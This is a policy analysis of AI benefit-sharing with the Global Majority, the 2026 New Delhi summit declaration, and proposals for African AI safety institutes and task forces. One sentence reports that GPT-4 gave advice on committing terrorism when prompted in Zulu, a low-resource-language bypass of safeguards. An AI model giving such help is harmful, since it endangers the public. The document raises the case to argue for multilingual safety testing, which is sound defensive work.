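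The third step is the weakest. A licence binds a ministry that cares about its reputation and can be sued, but it won't stop a thief who has copied the weights. The provider would still need technical controls. The most reliable one is to keep the weights on its own servers, but that takes away much of what the local engineers gained in the second step. The comparison with medicines is also limited. A capable manufacturer can often make a drug once it has the patent rights and the recipe, whereas a licence to an AI technique doesn't come with the chips, data and experience needed to use it at scale. Patent pools would therefore probably do less for frontier AI than they did for medicines, though they are also fairly safe, because published patents contain no secrets. Cheaper licences for finished models look more useful.

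### Proliferation and dependence

The objection that sharing will spread dangerous capabilities is strongest for chips and weights, and both papers include a response to it in their designs, safety assurance in the 2024 paper and non-proliferation in the 2025 paper. This leaves open who decides which capabilities are too dangerous. In practice, frontier states and their companies decide, and a government they turn away can rarely check whether the reason was security or trade. An independent assessment would help, and the Network's institutes could in principle provide one, but only a few of them have early access to unreleased models.

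Critics from the other side worry more about who is sharing AI than about misuse. Wiaterek and Snoeij argue that benefit-sharing is becoming a form of soft-power rivalry between the United States and China, much like foreign aid. It may affect the world order more than aid does, because fewer middle powers can offer an alternative supply of AI. They also find the historical record discouraging. Countries that provide genetic resources for medical research have usually not received a share of the resulting products, such as those for pandemics, and space exploration has left most of the Global Majority behind despite the UN's call for it to benefit all humankind.

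This is a problem for interest alignment, because a frontier state that shares to serve its own interests will tend to prefer arrangements that keep recipients dependent. *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power, though it describes the distinction as fuzzy. One of the two uses it considers for benefit-sharing is to secure the American lead and so allow more time for safety work. A recipient might reasonably accept such a deal, since a monitored model is better than none, but should not see it as a step towards independence.

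The second pillar is a partial answer, because a country with its own engineers and data can change suppliers more easily. Wiaterek and Snoeij also wanted Global Majority states to use whatever bargaining power they have, and suggested India as a possible champion. India was the largest open market for the big technology companies and OpenAI's second-largest market, and it was about to host the next AI summit.

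### The India AI Impact Summit

Two months before that summit, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative called for India to create an AI Public Infrastructure Initiative, modelled on its digital payments system, to offer models, data sets and computing credits to partner countries. It wanted the final declaration to commit signatories to open-weight models, culturally representative data and responsible licensing. It also asked the summit to commission a review, led by the Global Majority, of AI's benefits and harms after deployment, because harms such as exploitative data-labelling work are under-recorded. Finally, it asked the summit to assemble an intellectual property framework along the lines described above, and to promote coalitions of countries with a common need, such as computing power or skills, instead of Northern and Southern blocs.

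The summit took place in New Delhi in February 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that it was the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South. Support for the declaration grew after the closing day. Business Today reported an early count of 86 countries in *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026), and within days the Global Government Forum reported 89 countries and the EU in *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). Both the United States and China signed.

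India and its partners did part of what the Initiative wanted on shared infrastructure. The summit produced a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which promotes affordable access to basic AI resources and support for local innovation. But in the declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, the signatories only "take note of" the Charter and describe it as voluntary and non-binding. The declaration also supports open-source AI applications, which is much weaker than a commitment to open-weight models. The closest match to what the Initiative wanted was Maitri, an Indian proposal for a platform to share computing power, data and models. Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* records the summit session where it came up.

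The proposed review fared worse. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) lists a Global AI Impact Commons, where countries can find and copy successful uses of AI, and a Trusted AI Commons, a repository of tools and benchmarks. The Global AI Impact Commons could cover the half of the review about beneficial uses. Neither commons is a study of harms in developing countries, and the intellectual property framework has no obvious counterpart.

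On the margins of the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact on the security of AI and semiconductor supply chains, which was not the kind of coalition the Initiative had in mind. CircleID's *AI the squandered opportunity in India* treats this as a geopolitical realignment with consequences for the whole Global South. The Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore (ISAS, 2026) gives a more measured reading, in which India wants to convene the Global South, attract investment and shape norms without committing itself to a binding global regime. India can pursue these aims together, but they are less helpful to a small country that hoped India would bargain on its behalf.

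Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, credit the summit with putting the Global Majority's needs on the agenda, but object that nobody will track whether governments keep their voluntary commitments. They warn that without more autonomy, Global Majority countries may end up renting models from the big technology companies. 9DASHLINE's *India’s AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility* also criticises the lack of enforcement and the reliance on industry to regulate itself. A binding text would probably have lost the United States, China or both, so the agreement's broad support depended largely on its weakness.

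### After New Delhi

That June, Stan (2026) reported in *China pitches free AI for the developing world* that the G7 had discussed giving "trusted partners" access to leading American models, while China offered cheap or free ones and invited every country to join a new organisation for AI cooperation. The G7's idea is close to safety assurance if trust depends on security measures that any government can adopt. If trust depends on alliances, most Global Majority countries will be excluded whatever precautions they take. China's offer also makes refusing access riskier for the United States, because a country it turns away may adopt a Chinese model, leaving the United States with no say in the safeguards.

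Countries could reduce their dependence on both by pooling computing power. *Compute as Power* (Connerly, 2026) describes a discussion of this at Duke University that the Oxford initiative supported. Together, several countries could reach a scale that none could afford alone, and they would control prices and access themselves. They would also need rules on who contributes, who gets time on the machines when demand exceeds supply, and who settles disputes. Otherwise the largest contributors could dictate the allocation, leaving smaller members dependent on them instead.

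The Oxford initiative returned to the subject on 24 September 2026 in *Equitable Compute Cooperation and the Role of the G20*. The initiative's research listing gives no authors for the paper, so it doesn't show whether Adan helped write it.

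## An African agenda for AI safety

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., August 2025) focuses on Africa, whereas Adan's two papers on access cover the Global Majority as a whole, and it deals more with AI's dangers than with its benefits. It sets out the risks that AI poses in Africa, assesses what governments there have done about them, and makes five recommendations, the most ambitious of which is an African AI Safety Institute. Samuel Segun led the work at the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank that Rachel Adams founded. Adan is twentieth of the 25 authors, most of whom work at African institutions, so the paper is weaker evidence of Adan's own views than the two on access.

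### A broader meaning of safety

Segun and colleagues define AI safety to cover much more than the Network's institutes test for. Their definition includes ethical, social, economic and environmental harm as well as technical failures and threats to human existence, so a lost job can be a safety problem just as a cyberattack can. They worry that powerful states will focus on technical risks and leave social and economic effects out of global rules, which would harm the regions most exposed to those effects.

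The three classes of risk come from the International AI Safety Report 2025. The first is malicious use, where someone uses AI to do deliberate harm. OpenAI reported that a self-described youth organisation had used ChatGPT to write comments and articles meant to influence Ghana's latest presidential election, and closed the accounts. This is good evidence of an attempt, but not that it changed any votes. The second is malfunction, where a system fails at its task, as when Meta's automated moderation missed hate speech and violent posts during the Tigray War in Ethiopia. The third is systemic risk, which comes from the wide use of AI even when it works as intended. Kenya, for example, has sought outsourced office work, and an industry association counts almost two million digital workers there. Firms in richer countries may soon find it cheaper to automate that office work than to send it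 abroad.

The broad definition usefully covers the harms that Africans are most likely to face. But it goes beyond Segun and colleagues' own wording, which ties safety to frontier AI, because a moderation filter or a police camera doesn't need a frontier model. According to Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, told a session of the India summit in February 2026 that AI that creates dependency, or extracts African data while the value builds up elsewhere, would be an undesirable outcome for the continent. These are serious complaints, but no test of a model would detect such harms, and the remedies lie in trade, competition law and bargaining. A government can reasonably plan for all of these risks together, but an institute with a few dozen staff would need a much shorter list, and Segun and colleagues don't rank the risks.

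### How much African governments have done

Their main evidence comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, which the Global Center itself compiles. The first edition covered 138 countries, 41 of them African, and one of its 19 areas was safety, accuracy and reliability. Researchers looked for evidence of government frameworks, government actions, and work by non-state actors in this area. They found at least one of these in 11 of the 41 African countries (26.8%), and all three only in Kenya. Africa's average score in this area was the lowest of any region.

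The standard was low enough that a government could score by promising to write a policy. Kenya's evidence on frameworks was a passage in its Digital Masterplan about the need for a national AI plan that would keep systems safe. In other ways, the figure may be too harsh. The data run from November 2021 to November 2023, so they start a year before ChatGPT and miss the policy framework that South Africa released for comment in 2024. Researchers can also overlook unpublished work. Segun and colleagues point out that 36 African countries have data protection laws and 39 have laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime, which gives regulators something to build on.

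A second edition of the index came out in July 2026, with data up to September 2025. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reports an average score of 22 out of 100 for the 39 African countries it covers, against roughly 35 worldwide. These scores can't be compared with the earlier 26.8%, because the new edition groups its indicators differently and separates the existence of a policy from its implementation. The new results do suggest that the problem now lies in enforceability. Researchers found 170 cases of an African country having a framework for one of the index's policy areas, but only 21% of these were legally enforceable. Kenya ranked third in Africa, after Nigeria and Egypt, but it was also one of three countries, with Ghana and Uganda, where the researchers documented AI uses that they class as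 an unacceptable risk. Kenya had more evidence of activity on safety than any other African country in the first edition, so such evidence is evidently a poor guide to how well people are protected.

### The African Union's strategy and the recommendations

The African Union (AU), to which all 55 African states belong, published a Continental AI Strategy in 2024. The eleventh of its 15 action areas is technical standards for safety and security. In that section, the AU asks governments to write flexible rules for advanced systems and calls for an annual AI safety conference and an expert group on AI's effects on peace and security. According to ScienceAfrica, a first phase in 2025 and 2026 covers governance and skills, and the main AI projects follow from 2028. Segun and colleagues welcome the strategy but find it thin on technical measures. Its success depends on whether member states turn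 it into law.

Segun and colleagues base their own recommendations on human rights. They want governments to write enforceable safeguards against discrimination and surveillance, and communities affected by an AI system to have a say in how it is used. They also want far more public education, through free online courses, school lessons and media campaigns. A national survey of 3,095 South Africans provides evidence of the need. About two-thirds had a very limited grasp of what "AI" means, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026).

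Another recommendation is an early-warning system for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation on social media, messaging services and radio, together with benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in more than 25 African languages. The benchmarks are probably the most useful small item in the plan, because models are less reliable in languages with little training data. For example, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave advice on committing terrorism when asked in Zulu.

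The monitoring is riskier. Segun and colleagues write that many African leaders have a poor record of tolerating opposition, and they mention a Nigerian request for access to Twitter's systems to delete posts. A tool that scans private messages for incendiary narratives would be very useful to such a government. Yet Segun and colleagues want the authorities, along with journalists and community groups, to receive the warnings and act on them quickly. The human rights safeguards would have to be in force before anyone switched the system on, but the paper doesn't include that requirement.

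They would also turn the AU's planned conference into a permanent forum with a mandate of at least ten years. The forum would publish a yearly report on AI safety in Africa, draft model laws, and negotiate with technology companies for the whole continent. Negotiating together could matter most, because a company would find it harder to ignore 55 countries than one small country asking for better safeguards in its own language.

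### An African AI Safety Institute

Segun and colleagues want to build on Kenya's membership in the Network by creating a single institute for the whole continent. It would test models that African developers build, study how AI risks appear in the region, and develop policies and detection tools. It could also set up local teams for particular problems, such as the manipulation of public opinion, and help regulators who lack technical staff.

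They also want it to evaluate frontier models, which they say requires it to secure advanced computing power. They cite figures showing that Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers and about 2% of its data centres. This shortage is a more serious obstacle for some tests than for others. An evaluator who questions a closed model over the internet uses the developer's computers and mostly needs money and permission. Running a large open-weight model, or having one AI system grade thousands of another's answers, can take many chips, though still far fewer than training such a model.

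Some computing power is already reaching the continent. UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* quotes Italy's ambassador to Kenya, who said the forum had distributed 1.5 million GPU hours with Cineca, an Italian supercomputing centre, as well as credits for Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. The GPU hours are equivalent to about 170 chips running for a year. They would support a lot of testing, but an institute that relied on such gifts might test a company's models on computing time donated by that company.

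The institute would represent African priorities in global discussions and contribute its own methods. Its standing would depend on who backed it, but Segun and colleagues name no host or budget and don't say whether it would belong to the AU, a group of governments or a university. Under Adan, Guest and Araujo's membership tiers, an institute with an AU mandate might claim a vote, while a university centre would be an observer. Neither would have a right to access unreleased models. The institute's best bargaining asset would be people who can write and judge tests in African languages, whom the Network already needs.

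### A task force under the Africa AI Council

Three months earlier, two of the paper's other co-authors had helped propose a plan that could start sooner. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) advised the Africa AI Council, which Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries, was then setting up. It recommended that the Council first bring together a temporary working group of existing African experts to agree a common position on AI risks and represent the Council at international meetings. A permanent task force would then check that models used in Africa meet safety standards, and do the research governments need before they can write sensible rules.

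The main arguments for a task force are speed and cost. Plans for national AI governance commonly allow 12 to 24 months or longer, and few countries have enough specialists to staff their own safety body. A task force could use the staff of an existing research group, such as the ILINA Program or the Wits MIND Institute. As countries built their own safety units, it would gradually become a forum for exchanging methods. Segun and colleagues envisage a lasting research centre with its own testing capacity, which would be more useful once it existed but would take longer to fund.

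The task force's weak point is its parent body, the Council. Smart Africa's head, Lacina Koné, described the Council's purpose as using AI to transform African economies, and Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo expect it to avoid heavy regulation. A safety team would find it awkward to tell such a body that a popular product should be delayed. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo also describe Africa as excluded from the Network, which overlooks Kenya's membership, though one country's representative can hardly speak for the other 54.

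Still, the task force looks like the better first step. Africa's scarcest resource in AI safety is experienced people, and a small team can start with those already available. If the task force proved useful, governments could later give it its own budget and the independence of an institute.

### Whether safety spending helps innovation

Either body would compete for money with clinics, power lines and AI projects expected to bring quicker returns. In September 2025 Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan argued that spending on safety and security helps emerging economies to innovate. Their argument is partly about avoiding losses, such as those from the Costa Rican ransomware attack, and partly about gains.

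They argue that technology works better when its buyers plan for local conditions. The Philippines spent more than $2 billion on the Bataan nuclear plant, which never produced power, and they blame this kind of failure on neglect of local risks such as a shortage of engineers. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, includes safety standards in its programmes to build countries' nuclear skills and infrastructure. Another reason to work on safety is that it builds trust. Kenyans took up M-PESA, a mobile money service, partly because it was secure and backed by solid institutions, and clear rules can reassure foreign investors in a similar way. Finally, countries that work on safety have more influence over global rules. India, for example, used its 2023 G20 presidency to promote public digital systems with safeguards built in from the start.

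Many African leaders put adoption first. Koné has warned that failing to invest in AI would mean "a definite economic setback" and growing dependence on the United States and China. On a panel about AI adoption, the AU's infrastructure commissioner, Lerato Mataboge, listed digital infrastructure, skills, good data and funding, but not safety, as the critical obstacles, according to the African Union. When African leaders launched the Africa AI Council at the Kigali summit in April 2025, TechArena (2025) described its priorities as health, education and agriculture. The reasoning is that a country with few AI systems has little to make safe, and an engineer who tests models isn't building one for farmers. Foreign developers and the richer institutes will also test the big models anyway.

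The examples in the article don't settle this. Each is a single case whose outcome was already known, and the article doesn't estimate what a government gains per dollar of safety spending. M-PESA's security was a feature of one product with paying customers, which is quite different from a public programme to evaluate AI. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan also write that trust in AI is already high in the Global Majority because people can see its benefits. If so, adoption has produced trust without much spending on safety, as the other side would predict. Their best reply would be that such trust is easily lost after a bad failure.

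Their argument is much stronger for some kinds of safety work than for others. A ministry that plans to give nurses a chatbot should test whether it gives sound advice in the languages patients speak, and foreign laboratories are unlikely to do that for it. The test is cheap compared with a failed national programme, and it requires the same data and skills as adoption. Testing whether frontier models can help people make biological weapons, by contrast, is expensive, Britain and the United States already do it, and a poor country would gain little by repeating the work. Even an adoption-first government has good reason to pay for the first kind of testing, and can leave most of the second to others if it gets to see the results.

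### What exists by late 2026

No African government or AU body appears to have opened an AI safety institute. The nearest equivalent is the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which the University of Cape Town and the Global Center launched on 28 September 2025 (Julius, *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*, 2025). Its leaders, Jonathan Shock and Rachel Adams, both co-wrote the August paper. One large project works with community groups to build a register of the ways AI harms women and girls, which fits the paper's broad idea of safety. But the Hub is an academic centre with no official mandate, and AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) lists its backers as Canada's development research agency and the British foreign ministry. In February 2026, the Global Center also helped found the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, a group of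 15 organisations that wants evidence from poorer countries to inform safety standards.

South Africa came closest to creating a state institute. In March 2026 its cabinet approved a draft national policy that included an AI Safety Institute, along with a commission, an ethics board, an ombudsperson and a compensation fund. The government soon withdrew the draft because at least six of its 67 references were fabricated, apparently by an AI tool, according to acts.co.za's *Withdrawal of Draft National AI Policy* (2026). Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026) reported that the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, called it "a major embarrassment". A new draft is due before cabinet by March 2027, and the public will comment only after that, according to van Rooyen (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*.

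Smart Africa's board formally established the Africa AI Council in November 2025, according to 35Nord's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025). There is no public sign yet of the safety task force. A separate Africa Public Interest AI Council will advise governments on AI rules, local languages and data ownership, according to Njaaga's *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?* The AU had appointed its advisory group on AI, peace and security by August 2025, but its annual safety conference was still only planned at that point. It is unclear whether the AU has held one since.

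Most of the other new bodies exist to spread AI or build skills. Rwanda approved a National AI Agency in June 2026, its first institution devoted entirely to AI (Whitehead, 2026, *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency*). Kenya set up a centre of excellence for AI training at JKUAT, a public university, in December 2025. Eswatini's new standards centre is closer to what Segun and colleagues wanted. It is meant to help African businesses adopt AI responsibly and rely less on foreign assessments (Omelo, *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*). If the centre can test products to a standard that buyers accept, it may give other small states a cheaper starting point than a full institute.
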